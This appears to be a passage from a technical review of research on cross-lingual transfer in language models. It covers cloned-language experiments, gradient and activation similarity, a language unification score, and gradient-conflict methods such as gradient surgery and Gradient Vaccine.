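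The first is that the backward signals differ. At the end of the network, the backward signal is a weighted sum of the rows of the output matrix, which has one row per token. Once the model can tell the clones apart, the sum for a sentence in either clone involves almost only the rows of that clone's tokens. If the model has learned the two sets of rows independently, the two sums point in unrelated directions. This is plausible for the balanced model, because its input embeddings for the two clones have a cosine of 0.02. For one token and one weight matrix, an activation cosine of 0.88 and a gradient cosine of 0.07 would imply a backward-signal cosine of about 0.08. On this account, the balanced model represents the two clones similarly in its early layers but processes them differently afterwards. The hidden states fit this, as their similarity falls steadily from layer 4 onwards in the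 balanced model and stays above 0.9 until layer 9 in the imbalanced one.

The second explanation is that a component common to all tokens makes the hidden states look more similar than they are. The researchers checked for this in the embeddings by comparing them with random pairs, but they report no such baseline for the hidden states. The English–French results are a reason to suspect such a component. In the balanced model with disjoint vocabularies, English and French tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.88 in layer 4, the same as the clones, and 0.68 in layer 1, where the clones had 0.55. Translations can't be more equivalent than exact copies, so some of the similarity must come from something other than common content.

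Schäfer and colleagues suspected that this oddity came from their method of pairing English tokens with French ones, which looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity. When they applied the same method to the cloned languages, the balanced model's cosines rose only slightly, and only in the last layers, so the pairing is unlikely to be the main cause.

Both explanations can be true, and subtracting each language's average hidden state would help to separate them. If the cosine in layer 4 then fell from 0.88 to near 0, the similarity would be mostly a common component. If it stayed high, the difference would have to be in the backward signals.

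### English and French

For the second part of the study, Schäfer and colleagues trained a separate 16,000-token vocabulary on public-domain French books. They used it in models with disjoint vocabularies and models with anchored ones. The parallel sequences were now English and French versions of the same Europarl text. The perplexities and TEff values in the table are for French, or for EN₂ with the clones. The monolingual models were trained on the same number of tokens in the language reported.

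| Languages | Split | Gradient cosine | Perplexity | Monolingual perplexity | TEff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, disjoint | 50/50 | 0.07 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 0.89 |
| Clones, disjoint | 90/10 | 0.53 | 32.8 | 48.4 | 2.08 |
| English–French, disjoint | 50/50 | 0.04 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 0.82 |
| English–French, disjoint | 90/10 | 0.05 | 31.9 | 34.1 | 1.05 |
| English–French, anchored | 50/50 | 0.17 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 0.88 |
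| English–French, anchored | 90/10 | 0.14 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 1.27 |

Imbalance again helped the rarer language, though less than it did with the clones. Making French the dominant language had a similar effect, with a TEff for English of 1.33 in the anchored model. But this time the gradient cosine hardly changed. In the anchored models it was slightly lower with imbalance, and in the disjoint models it was close to zero at both splits. One version of the paper gives the disjoint figures as 0.05 for 50/50 and 0.04 for 90/10, the reverse of the order in the table, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful here. The hidden states didn't become clearly more similar either.

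Anchoring had a larger effect on the gradients than imbalance did. The researchers take the higher cosines as a sign of better alignment between the languages, and anchoring improved performance in both. Merging a small part of the two vocabularies also helped a lot in their experiments with cloned languages. But some of the increase in cosine may come only from names and punctuation that appear in both sentences.

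### Why French improved without more similar gradients

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models of this size rely mostly on surface features of each language. English and French don't share these features as clones do, so a small model has less to reuse between them. Larger models may do better because they capture more of the meaning, which is easier to transfer. The scaling results partly fit this explanation. In the 90/10 setting, the French TEff almost doubled with a larger model but fell below 1 with longer training, whereas the TEff of the rarer clone rose above 3 with twice the text. The mixing schedule that helped the clones also made the anchored model worse in both languages, with perplexities of 28.9 in English and 19.3 in French, compared with 26.0 and 19.0 for a constant 50/50 mix.

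The decline with longer training is consistent with *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2024), a study of language models for 250 languages. As the datasets grew, adding multilingual text began to hurt performance in both high-resource and low-resource languages, probably because the models had limited capacity.

This explanation accounts for the low gradient cosines, but not for why French still gained from imbalance. Part of the answer may be that TEff rises with imbalance even if the amount of sharing stays the same. The anchored 90/10 model saw 120 million French tokens and 1,080 million English ones. With a French TEff of 1.27, it performed like a monolingual model trained on 152 million tokens, so each English token was worth about 0.03 French tokens. At the same rate, the 600 million English tokens in the 50/50 model would be worth 18 million French ones, giving a TEff of only 1.03.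 The actual figure was 0.88, so English must also have hurt the balanced model's French, perhaps by taking up capacity.

By the same calculation, each EN₁ token was worth about 0.12 EN₂ tokens in the 90/10 clones. If that rate were constant, the balanced clones would have a TEff of 1.12 instead of 0.89, so the TEff of 2.08 at 90/10 doesn't show on its own that imbalance increased sharing between clones. The gradient cosine also rose, and at larger scale the imbalanced models performed better on both clones, which is separate evidence that sharing increased.

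Timing is another possibility, because the researchers computed the gradients only in trained models. Training on English may have improved the model's French mainly early on, for example by teaching it to use the preceding words at all. By the end, further training on either language may have done little to improve the other.

Gradient length may also matter. A model that has seen little French makes larger errors in French, so its French gradients may be longer. An English training step could then help French more even if the cosine stays at 0.05. Comparing inner products as well as cosines at several checkpoints would test both explanations.

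### Limits of the experiment

The gradient results for clones differ too much between the two splits for small measurement flaws to explain. The English–French results are harder to interpret. The paper gives one average per model, with no spread across sentences or training runs, and the gap between 0.17 and 0.14 could easily be noise.

The gradient cosines have no baseline, so part of the 0.53 may come from the parliamentary style of the text rather than the content of each sentence. Even that part would be evidence that the same weights respond to this style in both clones, because a network that processed the clones separately would not have such similar gradients. The missing baseline therefore weakens conclusions about how the network processes particular sentences more than conclusions about how it processes the clones in general. It matters more in the anchored English–French models,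 where common tokens alone might account for much of a cosine as low as 0.17.

The experiments are also small by current standards. The largest model has 336 million parameters, and the longest training run used 4.8 billion tokens. Schäfer and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the trends hold for modern language models. They studied only English and French, which are both Indo-European and written in the Latin alphabet. Languages with less in common could have even less similar gradients, or a model large enough to rely on meaning could give a different result.

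### Later experiments with artificial languages

Two studies from 2026 used artificial languages to investigate when models transfer knowledge between languages. Neither compared gradients, but both tested explanations for the cloned-language results.

Cosma (2026), in *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models*, generated two languages, A and B, with the same grammar and the same rules for which properties can describe which things, but with different words. The stem "caqujna", for example, might appear as "nawcaqjna" in A and "agcaqujna" in B. Cosma withheld a quarter of the property words in B from training and tested whether the model could still produce them for the right subjects after seeing those properties only in A. The study covers 700 training runs, which differ in the proportions of the two languages, the similarity between their words, and their vocabularies.

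More text in B improved performance on the withheld words, and did so more strongly and consistently than making the words of A and B more alike. This is compatible with the benefit of imbalance, which was measured differently. In the clone experiment, too, the model with more EN₂ text had lower perplexity in EN₂ (26.1 against 32.8), and the rarer clone did better only relative to a monolingual model with the same amount of text. Cosma also never gave B more than half as much text as A, so the experiment has no balanced model for comparison.

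Models with smaller vocabularies were generally better at producing the withheld words, because a tokeniser with few tokens splits words into short fragments that often occur in both languages. A larger vocabulary has room for whole words, which belong to only one language. For each withheld word, Cosma measured how much its tokens overlapped with those of words the model had seen. The average overlap correlated at 0.62 with the best performance on the withheld words. These shared fragments work much like the anchors in the English–French models. The main clone experiment used fully disjoint vocabularies, so a word that never appeared in training could not benefit in this way.

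Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, used arithmetic instead of text. They trained small one-layer transformers to add numbers from 0 to 112 in two languages with no tokens in common, with sums of 113 or more wrapping around like hours on a clock. Both languages had the same training examples, so this is in effect a balanced clone experiment.

After training, the models could add in both languages, but the activations for the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.015. The answers still lay in almost the same eight-dimensional subspace, with an overlap of 0.944 (1 means identical), compared with 0.216 between separately trained models. The models also relied on this subspace. Deleting the directions found for one language lowered accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for directions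 found in a separate model. So the languages shared a space for their answers but arranged the numbers differently within it.

Addition alone doesn't determine which number is which. If 3 + 5 = 8, then doubling every number gives 6 + 10 = 16, which is also correct. A network can therefore treat the second language's "3" as the first language's "6", and so on, and still get every sum right. There are 12,656 such ways to rearrange the numbers. Subtraction fixes the position of zero, because any number minus itself is zero. In models that learned subtraction, the activations for zero had a cosine of 0.907 between the languages, while those for the other numbers averaged −0.016. Training the models to pick the larger of two numbers as well fixes the position of every number, and the average cosine rose to 0.843.

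Riemenschneider and Frank then trained a classifier in one language to recognise whether an answer was a particular number, and tested it in the other. In models that had learned only subtraction, its accuracy in the new language was 85% for 0 but 49% for 1 (guessing gives 50%). In models that had learned both addition and the larger-number task, it was 78% for 0 and 77% for 1. Transfer therefore depended on whether the individual numbers matched across the languages, even though the languages had a common subspace in every case.

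These results support the suspicion that the balanced clone model's hidden states overstate how much computation it shares between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank subtract each language's average before computing cosines, which removes any component that all answers have in common. Two languages can occupy the same region of activation space, and even use the same directions, without corresponding words being in the same place.

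But ambiguity about which word corresponds to which can't be the whole reason why balanced clones fail to align. English has far more constraints than addition, and a text can hardly stay correct if "cat" and "piano" are swapped throughout. Equal proportions don't prevent alignment either, since the models that learned addition and the larger-number task aligned their two languages after seeing both equally often. Those models had a much smaller problem to solve, though, and went through their training set 50,000 times. Longer training did not help the balanced clones of English in the same way, since their TEff fell as the amount of text grew.

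## Gradient similarity and the transfer of facts between synthetic languages

The cloned-language experiments include gradient cosines for too few finished models to tell whether models with more similar gradients generally transfer more between languages. Blum and colleagues trained many small transformers on pairs of invented languages and measured both gradient similarity and transfer.

Because they invented the languages, they could also choose which facts a model saw in each one. Controlling this is laborious with natural text. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied which facts a model trained on English could still recall after further training on Persian. To test this without the model reading the facts in Persian, they had to delete sentences from a corpus of about 60 billion tokens. Deleting only the sentences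 that mentioned both the subject and the answer left traces of the facts behind.

### One fact, from training to test

The facts are the city and year of a person's birth and the city and year of their death. For each type of fact, each language has several templates, which are random strings of tokens with a slot for the person and, at the end, a slot for the answer. Filled in with Alice Brown and Berlin, a birth-city template from each language looks like this:

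- "h 56 109 1961 Watkinss Alice Brown divorced Mend Berlin"
- "Al Wri Palmers Alice Brown 1955 Wheelers Pay Schmid Berlin"

The words in the templates have no meaning of their own, so a model can learn what a template expresses only from the people and answers that appear in it. Blum and colleagues use English and Spanish in their explanations to keep them readable, and this section likewise uses "was born in" and "nació en" in place of the meaningless strings.

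Some facts are parallel, which means that the training set contains them in every template of both languages. The rest appear in one language only. Suppose Alice Brown's birthplace is an English-only fact:

1. The training set contains "Alice Brown was born in Berlin", and perhaps the same fact in other English templates, but it leaves out at least one.
2. The in-language test uses an omitted template, such as "Alice Brown's life started in". The model should continue with "Berlin".
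3. The cross-language test uses the Spanish templates, such as "Alice Brown nació en". The answer is again "Berlin".

The model has seen "nació en" with other people, and Alice Brown in English sentences, so it has to combine the two. Blum and colleagues varied the share of parallel facts from 0% to 30%. Their models follow the Pythia and Gemma 2 designs and typically have six layers, 128 activations per token and about 2 million parameters. After training, the models answered more than 99% of the in-language questions correctly, but their accuracy on the cross-language questions ranged from 40% to 100%.

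An accuracy of 40% may reflect less transfer than it seems to. Without parallel facts, the training data don't determine which Spanish city template is about birth and which is about death, because swapping their meanings would fit the data equally well. Riemenschneider and Frank found a similar ambiguity in addition. A model that knew both of Alice Brown's cities, but not which one the Spanish template asked for, would be right half the time.

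Years are less ambiguous than cities. The researchers generated each death year by adding a lifespan to the birth year, so death years are later on average, and a model could use this to tell birth-year templates from death-year templates. This may be why one of their models had perfect cross-language accuracy for years but not for cities.

### Gradients at the answer token

Blum and colleagues compare sentences by their activations and by their gradients. For the activations, they join those from all layers at the token just before the answer ("in" or "en") into one list. For the gradients, they differentiate the loss on the answer token alone with respect to the model's weights, using the approximation that Chang and colleagues developed for large models.

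They compare gradients because, they argue, two examples with similar gradients have a similar influence during training and are "processed by similar model parameters". The claim about influence follows from the formula for a small training step. The claim about parameters is an intuition, and it is weaker here because both sentences have the same answer, which makes their gradients somewhat similar however the model retrieves the fact.

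The activations also reflect the answer. In a Gemma model trained with 16% parallel facts, sentences about two people born in Madrid had more similar activations than sentences about one person born in Madrid and another born in Bern. Among the Madrid sentences, activations were more similar within a language than across languages. The researchers wanted to measure this difference between languages separately from the difference between cities.

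### The language unification score

They do so with a ratio. Let *X* be the sentences that state a fact in one language and *Y* the sentences that state it in the other. If sim(*X*, *Y*) is the average cosine between the two sets, then

score = the average, over facts, of sim(*X*, *Y*) / sim(*X*, *X*)

The score uses parallel facts from the training set, so computing it requires no test data. But it can't be computed this way for a model trained without parallel facts.

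Here is a calculation with invented cosines for two facts:

| Average cosine (invented) | Alice Brown was born in Berlin | John Smith died in Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| English sentences with Spanish sentences | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| English sentences with each other | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The score is 0.5, the average of the two ratios. A score of 1 would mean that changing the language makes no more difference than changing the template within a language. Blum and colleagues describe the denominator as the similarity of "semantically distinct" sentences, but their formula uses sentences about the same fact, and the table follows the formula.

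Dividing by the same-language cosine removes some of the similarity that comes from the common answer, since sentences in one language also share that answer. It also makes the score unstable when the cosines are small. If the same-language cosine is 0.01 and the cross-language cosine is 0.02, the ratio is 2, although both cosines are close to zero. This is more likely to affect gradients than activations, because gradients in large parameter spaces often have cosines near zero.

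### Similarity and recall across training runs

Across training runs, the correlation between a run's score and its accuracy on the cross-language questions was 0.94 when Blum and colleagues computed the score from gradients and 0.97 when they used activations.

They also tested whether they could use the score to choose good models. They trained 110 models that differed in the share of parallel facts (0% to 20%), the ratio of single-language examples between the two languages (1:1 to 20:1), and how many tokens each language's templates had in common. They repeatedly drew a third of the models, chose the best by various rules, and compared the cross-language accuracy of the chosen models. Choosing by the score worked about as well as choosing by a small cross-language test set. Choosing by in-language accuracy worked much worse, as expected if nearly every model does well on that test.

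The score was also useful for choosing a checkpoint within a run. It usually gave about the same quality as taking the last checkpoint with the highest in-language accuracy, but it avoided some cases where the model had begun to overfit.

Blum and colleagues warn that the correlation between unification and cross-language recall can be highly sensitive to how one measures unification. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise, from a model's activations, which language a sentence used to mention a person. They expected it to fail in models that treated the two languages alike, but its accuracy was much less closely related to cross-language recall than the score was.

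### How the languages come apart

Models that learn to transfer facts between languages differ early in training from those that don't. Blum and colleagues trained two models on the same facts, with the same number of examples and equal amounts of each language, but made 30% of the facts parallel for one model and 8% for the other. The 30% model eventually answered all the cross-language questions correctly, but the 8% model did not. The researchers compared the activations of 300 training sentences at several checkpoints. By around checkpoint 564, similarity in the 8% model depended mainly on language, so two sentences in the same language resembled each other more than two sentences with the same answer in different languages. The same pattern appeared in dozens of other models, in both activations and gradients, and was especially strong in the lowest layers.

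They explain this with two properties of the data. A text's language is *informative* if knowing it helps to predict the answer, and *extractable* if it is easy to recognise. If it is both, a model should learn to distinguish the languages before it learns the facts.

Suppose there are only two cities, and 80% of the answers in English sentences are Bern while 80% of those in Spanish sentences are Madrid. Before a model has learned any individual facts, guessing 50–50 gives an average loss of 0.69, while giving 80% probability to the more common city in each language gives 0.50. Distinguishing the languages is therefore useful early in training. Once the model has learned where each person was born, distinguishing them no longer helps, but by then the model may already represent the two languages differently.

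To test this, the researchers added new single-language facts to a dataset with less than 10% parallel facts, in two ways. If the year 1911 occurred 30 times as an answer in English and 10 times in Spanish, the *balanced* dataset would gain 20 Spanish sentences with that answer, and the *imbalanced* one would gain 20 English sentences. Both datasets have the same facts and the same amount of parallel data. The models trained on imbalanced data consistently had the worst cross-language accuracy, and their activations were more clearly divided by language. Balancing improved accuracy even without any parallel facts.

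**Extractability.** By default, the tokeniser treats each word as one token, so a single template word reveals the language. The researchers replaced it with a character-level tokeniser and tested two versions of the templates. In one, both languages' templates were in lower case, so the model had to read several characters to recognise the language. In the other, the second language's templates were in upper case, so a single template letter revealed the language. Names and answers were the same in both versions. At the same share of parallel facts, the all-lower-case models had the highest cross-language accuracy.

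Adding templates also improved transfer substantially when no single token revealed the language, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

The effect also appears in logistic regression, a much simpler model than a transformer. The inputs were a marker for the language and a marker for each person or thing, and the person or thing markers alone were enough to predict every answer. When language explained none of the variation in the answers, the model was right about every new combination of language and person or thing. Accuracy on new combinations fell to 77.9% when language explained 5% of the variation and to 73.3% when it explained 10%, while same-language accuracy stayed at 100%.

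The idea that easy features dominate comes partly from Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs both to copy one input and to decide whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both tasks perfectly, but the copied input accounted for far more of the variation in its activations. Training on the harder task first narrowed this gap but did not close it.

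This finding is also a reason to interpret low scores cautiously, because an easy feature such as language could lower them even in a network that computes the facts the same way for both languages. In the models of Blum and colleagues, though, low scores came with poor transfer, so the separation was more than a harmless language marker.

### What else could produce the correlation

The share of parallel facts is an obvious candidate for a common cause, because it also correlates strongly with cross-language accuracy. Stating a fact in both languages teaches the model which templates correspond and reduces the link between language and answer. The score and the accuracy could therefore both rise with this share, even if the score gave no further information about accuracy. A correlation among runs with the same share would be a stricter test. The balanced and imbalanced datasets provide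 partial evidence of this kind, because the accuracy and the division by language both differed between them at a fixed share.

Parallel text doesn't always have such a large effect. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* describes four English–Finnish models with 1.4 billion parameters each, whose training text contained 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% translated sentences. The final similarity between the two languages was almost the same in all four. The Finnish texts covered far more than four types of fact, and a model can use many regularities besides translations to learn which Finnish words correspond to which English ones.

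Gradient similarity predicted transfer no better than activation similarity in this experiment. A likely reason is that both languages have the same answer tokens. If the model makes similar errors in predicting "Berlin" after both sentences, the backward signals near the output are almost parallel, and the gradient cosine there depends mostly on the activation cosine. The two measures differed in cloned languages with disjoint vocabularies, where the answers are different tokens. The gradients also come from training examples that the finished model predicts almost perfectly, so they are small and their direction may be noisy, which could explain their slightly lower correlation.

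In an 8-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues found that many of the training texts whose gradients best matched a factual prompt did not state the fact, but supported the answer through common entities, names or the type of relation. Because the languages share names and answers, the gradients of Alice Brown's English and Spanish sentences may match for similar reasons.

Transfer may depend on the shared tokens. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as what a fictional company sells, into the training text of bilingual models. Using how often each fact appeared in each language, they estimated how much one exposure in the other language helped, as a percentage of the effect of one exposure in the language of the question. For two copies of English with entirely separate tokens, including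 those for names and answers, the estimate was effectively zero: −2.6% in a 360-million-parameter model and −1.5% in a 7-billion-parameter one. It rose to 8.6% when matching tokens shared 20% of their embedding, and to 82.7% when they shared 50%.

These percentages are not comparable with the accuracies of Blum and colleagues, but they suggest that transfer in the synthetic languages would have been much lower if "Alice Brown" and "Berlin" had used different tokens in each language. They also show that balancing the data has a limited effect. Training on the same texts in both copies means that language doesn't help predict the content, yet the estimate was still −0.1%. Language does help predict which copy's tokens come next, and every token reveals the language.

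The language unification score starts high, at about 1, in an untrained network. It falls if the model learns to separate the languages, and rises again only if the model comes to treat them alike.

To correct for the score's high starting value, Blum and colleagues multiply it by the model's accuracy on the in-language test and call the result "unification+". An untrained network has an accuracy near 0, so its corrected score is also near 0. A trained model with a score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 99% would have a corrected score of 0.94. The correction matters for comparing checkpoints or unfinished runs, but it hardly changes the ranking of models that have all learned the facts in each language. The correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 come from trained models, so the high starting value doesn't explain them.

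The correction also doesn't remove similarity that has nothing to do with the fact. Suppose, with invented figures again, that one model has a cosine of 0.90 for the same fact across languages, 0.95 for the same fact within a language, and 0.88 for unrelated facts in different languages. Its score is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. In a second model the three cosines are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.05, so the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Subtracting the unrelated cosine from the other two before dividing gives 0.29 for the first model and 0.73 for the second, so the second model now scores higher.

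### A test on a larger model

An earlier version of the paper applied the score to Gemma-2-2B, a language model trained on natural text, using questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. Blum and colleagues computed an activation-based score for each fact and used it to predict whether the model could answer in another language. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.65, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. They describe the difference between successes and failures as significant at every layer, but the appendix lists *p*-values of about 0.11 for the first and last layers.

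This relationship is much weaker than a correlation of 0.97, though it concerns individual facts in one model, and whole models differ from each other more than facts do. Facts also tended to transfer better between languages with more words in common, as the extractability hypothesis predicts, with a correlation of 0.41 across language pairs. Accuracy was zero between English and Hebrew, although all the facts in the sample had Wikipedia pages in both languages, and 100% between English and Indonesian, where only 40% did.

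## Gradients averaged over whole languages

Blum and colleagues compare sentences that state the same fact. An older measurement compares whole languages by averaging the gradients of many English sentences, doing the same for many French ones, and taking the cosine of the two averages. The French sentences usually aren't translations of the English ones. Both measurements are called gradient similarity, but a high value means something different in each.

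### What averaging removes

Suppose every sentence's gradient is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other. The first has length 1 and is the same for all sentences in both languages. The second also has length 1 and is the same for all sentences within a language. The third has length 3 and depends on the content, and sentences about different things have third parts at right angles. A sentence and its translation have the same third part in network A, but third parts at right angles in network B.

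| Gradient cosine | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence and its translation | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Averages of 4,096 sentences and of their translations | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging the gradients over 4,096 sentences shrinks the third part to a length of about 0.05. The averages therefore can't show whether a network processes the content the same way in both languages, even if the sentences are exact translations.

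Averaging gradients over a language's data keeps what most of its sentences have in common. This includes grammar and frequent words, but also the subject matter and genre of the corpus. The averaged gradient also sets the direction of a plain gradient descent step on a large batch, so the cosine between two languages' averaged gradients shows how similarly training on each language would change the parameters.

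### Gradients within and between languages

A multilingual model can be worse in a language than a model trained on that language alone, a problem known as negative interference. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov looked for its causes in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020). They trained eight-layer models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text, each on English and one of six other languages. Every 10 steps they sampled batches of 4,096 sentences from both languages and computed the cosine similarity of the two gradients. For comparison, they did the same with two separate English batches.

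The two English samples had the most similar gradients, followed by French and English, and then Arabic and English. The gap was widest early in training, when the cosines between languages were negative and those within English were positive. The comparison of the two English samples makes it unlikely that random sampling caused the difference. But the Arabic and English Wikipedias also cover different subjects, which may explain some of it.

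The bilingual models showed interference. Single-language models did better at recognising names, tagging parts of speech and answering questions in every language except Swahili. Their average F1 score for recognising names was 86.9, compared with 84.7 for the bilingual models. The researchers link the interference to the gradients, but they show gradient results for only two language pairs, which is thin evidence.

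### What a negative cosine means

Researchers say that two gradients conflict when their cosine is negative. It is tempting to treat a negative value as an extreme case of low similarity, and so as a sign that the network keeps the languages apart. In fact it is evidence against complete separation. Suppose the English gradient for four weights is (1, 1, 0, 0). There are several possibilities for French:

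- If the French gradient is (0, 0, 1, 1), the cosine is 0 because the languages depend on different weights.
- If it is (1, −1, 0, 0), the cosine is also 0, but both languages depend on the same two weights. They agree about the first and disagree about the second.
- If it is (−1, −1, 0, 0), the cosine is −1, and the languages disagree about both weights.

A negative cosine means that some weights affect the loss in both languages, and that a small change to at least one of them would lower the loss in one language and raise it in the other. In the toy network with three weights, the cosine was −0.5 even though the two sentences shared an activation and a weight. So although similar gradients suggest similar parameters, dissimilar gradients may come either from different parameters or from opposite gradients on the same ones.

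Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov also tested the effect of giving each language its own copy of the feedforward layers, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. The average score for recognising names rose from 84.7 to 86.5, close to that of the single-language models. But when they fine-tuned the models on the task in one language and tested them in another, the score was only 13.8, compared with 57.4 when the layers were shared. Separating the layers removed most of the interference and most of the transfer, as one would expect if both came from shared weights.

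The negative cosines early in training may come partly from the output matrix, if the researchers included it in their measurement. Its gradients for two languages can oppose each other when the model can't yet distinguish the languages, even if the layers below process both in the same way.

### Language families in a translation model

In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) trained translation models with 375 million parameters on more than 8 billion sentence pairs, each pairing English with one of 25 languages. To control for content, they computed each language's gradient every 1,000 steps on the same 3,000 sentences, which they had in all 25 languages.

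The cosines clustered by language family. The European languages formed one large group, with the Slavic languages as a smaller group inside it. Among the Slavic languages, western ones such as Polish and Czech had the gradients most similar to those of Western European languages, and eastern ones such as Russian had the least similar. When the models translated from English, Nepali had negative cosines with most languages outside its own family. Differences in meaning can't explain this, because the sentences had the same meaning in every language.

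The cosines were generally higher for translation into English than out of it. Every language has the same correct output when translated into English, like the synthetic languages of Blum and colleagues, whereas the outputs are different words when translating out of English.

A single cosine similarity for the whole model can also hide opposite trends. In the first encoder layer, the cosine similarity between the gradients for English–French and English–Hindi translation rose from negative to positive during training. In the first decoder layer, it fell from positive to negative.

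To test whether gradient similarity affected translation quality, Wang and colleagues trained English–French translation together with one other language at a time. The French translations were better when the other language's gradients were more similar to those for French. Languages that resemble French could also help for reasons unrelated to gradients, so changing the gradients during training is a more direct test.

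Gradient surgery, or PCGrad, changes two gradients when they conflict by removing from each the part that opposes the other. If the English gradient is (2, 1) and the Hindi one is (−1, 1), their inner product is −1. Surgery changes the English gradient to (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to the Hindi one, so a small update using it no longer raises the Hindi loss. The method does nothing when the cosine is positive, even if it is unusually low for two closely related languages. Wang and colleagues' method, Gradient Vaccine, instead keeps a running average of the cosine for each pair of languages in each layer. When the current cosine falls below that average, the method adds enough of one gradient to the other to bring the cosine back up to the average.

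They tested both methods on translation from English into French, Czech, Hindi and Turkish, measuring quality by BLEU, which scores the overlap with human translations. The average score was 22.48 for ordinary training, 22.65 for surgery and 23.89 for Gradient Vaccine. For French alone, Gradient Vaccine raised the score from 37.24 to 39.27, but a model trained only on French reached 41.80, so conflict is probably not the only cause of interference. Limited capacity is another possible cause, and Wang and colleagues found that the differences between language families were larger in smaller models.

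### Grouping languages and dividing parameters

If some languages help each other and others interfere, one could train a separate model for each compatible group. *GradSim* chooses the groups by gradient similarity. The researchers compute the cosines between the languages' gradients while training one model on all the languages, then search for the division into groups with the highest total similarity and train one model per group.

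Their main test was to classify the sentiment of tweets in 12 African languages, with four groups:

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One model for all languages | 59.97 |
| One model per language | 68.29 |
| Groups by language family | 66.19 |
| Groups by typological features, such as syntax | 68.93 |
| Groups by similarity of activations in the fine-tuned model | 69.62 |
| Groups by gradient similarity | 71.34 |
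| Groups by measured transfer between every pair | 71.46 |

Grouping languages by gradients was almost as good as grouping them by measured transfer, which requires training on each language and testing on all the others. The gains were smaller on other tasks. In part-of-speech tagging across 27 languages, models trained on the gradient-based groups were 96.74% accurate, compared with 96.60% for a single model trained on all the languages.

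The groups also reflected the topics of the tweets. Swahili and Xitsonga belong to the same language family, but the most distinctive words in the Swahili tweets were about politics and administration, while those in the Xitsonga tweets were about everyday life. Amharic belongs to a different family, but its tweets were closer in topic to the Swahili ones. The gradient method grouped Swahili with Amharic, and training on these two together worked well, whereas training on Swahili and Xitsonga together hurt performance on both.

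Averaging gradients over a dataset keeps whatever its examples have in common, and how much of that is about language depends on the layer. In the classification layer, gradient similarity correlated at 0.70 with measured transfer, 0.39 with typological similarity and 0.47 with topic similarity. In the lowest layer, the correlations were 0.45, 0.85 and 0.07. Measuring only the lowest layer would therefore suggest that gradients follow grammar, while measuring only the classification layer would suggest that they follow the task and subject matter.

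Other researchers divide one model's parameters among languages instead of training several models. *Gradient Consistency-based Parameter Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Huo, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives each language its own subset of a translation model's parameters. Languages whose gradients agree more with the average gradient get more parameters, because these languages tend to help the others more.

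Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Group then Scale*, fine-tune a model on each language for ten steps and compare the resulting parameter changes, each roughly a sum of ten rescaled gradients. They then give each group of similar languages its own expert in the layers that changed most. These tended to be near the input and output, where Bandarkar and colleagues also found the largest differences in routing between languages.

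In a 560-million-parameter model, continued training on 18 languages gave an average perplexity of 21.6. Dividing the languages into six groups, each with its own experts, lowered it to 19.5 when the groups were based on measurements from the model, 19.8 when they were based on a database of typological, geographical and family features, and 20.9 when they were random. Both informed groupings clearly beat the random one, but in this case measuring the groups from the model was only slightly better than using the database.

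### Conflict in larger models

Later results differ on how common conflict is. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic. The gradient cosines between languages started high and declined during training, but seldom fell below −0.1. Related languages, such as English and German, had more similar gradients. Gradient surgery worked about as well as mixing the languages in each batch, since there was little conflict to remove. In the 2020 bilingual models, by contrast, the cosines were negative early in training. Those models were much smaller and had a different training task, and either difference could explain the contrast.

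Conflict seems to be more common when developers fine-tune a finished model. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, translated 1,630 conversations and reasoning examples into eight languages and fine-tuned several models on them. In Llama-3-8B, the gradient cosines between languages varied widely and were often negative. In Qwen3-8B, which was better at multilingual tasks from the start, they were mostly positive, with occasional sharp drops. Conflicts were most frequent in certain layers, often early or late ones. But the researchers counted a conflict at a training step if any of the 28 language pairs had a negative cosine, so the frequencies overstate how often a typical pair conflicts.

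They then applied surgery and two other conflict-reducing methods separately to each block of parameters. This raised average scores in the eight languages by 1.6 to 2.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.8 to 1.8 points over fine-tuning that balanced the languages in each batch. The largest gain on any test was 4.3 points, for translation into English.

Hoang and colleagues got similar results whether they divided the parameters by layer, into blocks of other sizes or not at all. The location of the conflicts, which was part of their reason for working block by block, therefore mattered little for the result. Surgery improved Llama-3-8B by 2.9 points and Qwen3-8B, where conflicts were less common, by 1.6 points.

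Averaged gradients can also help choose training examples. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *CONGRAD*, trained models in 10 languages on pairs of better and worse answers. They kept a running average of each language's gradients, used gradient surgery to remove conflicts between them, and added up the results. In the next round, they kept only the half of the examples in each language whose own gradients were closest to this sum. Models trained on the selected examples gave better answers than models trained on data filtered in other ways, including in languages outside the training set.

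A cosine near zero can count as a success in training. *Unified Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a method for adding languages to the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3. Ordinary fine-tuning left negative cosines between some of the new and old languages, and the method brought them close to zero, so that new languages interfere less with old ones. In the cloned-language experiment, by contrast, a cosine of 0.07 indicated that the model had failed to merge two copies of English.

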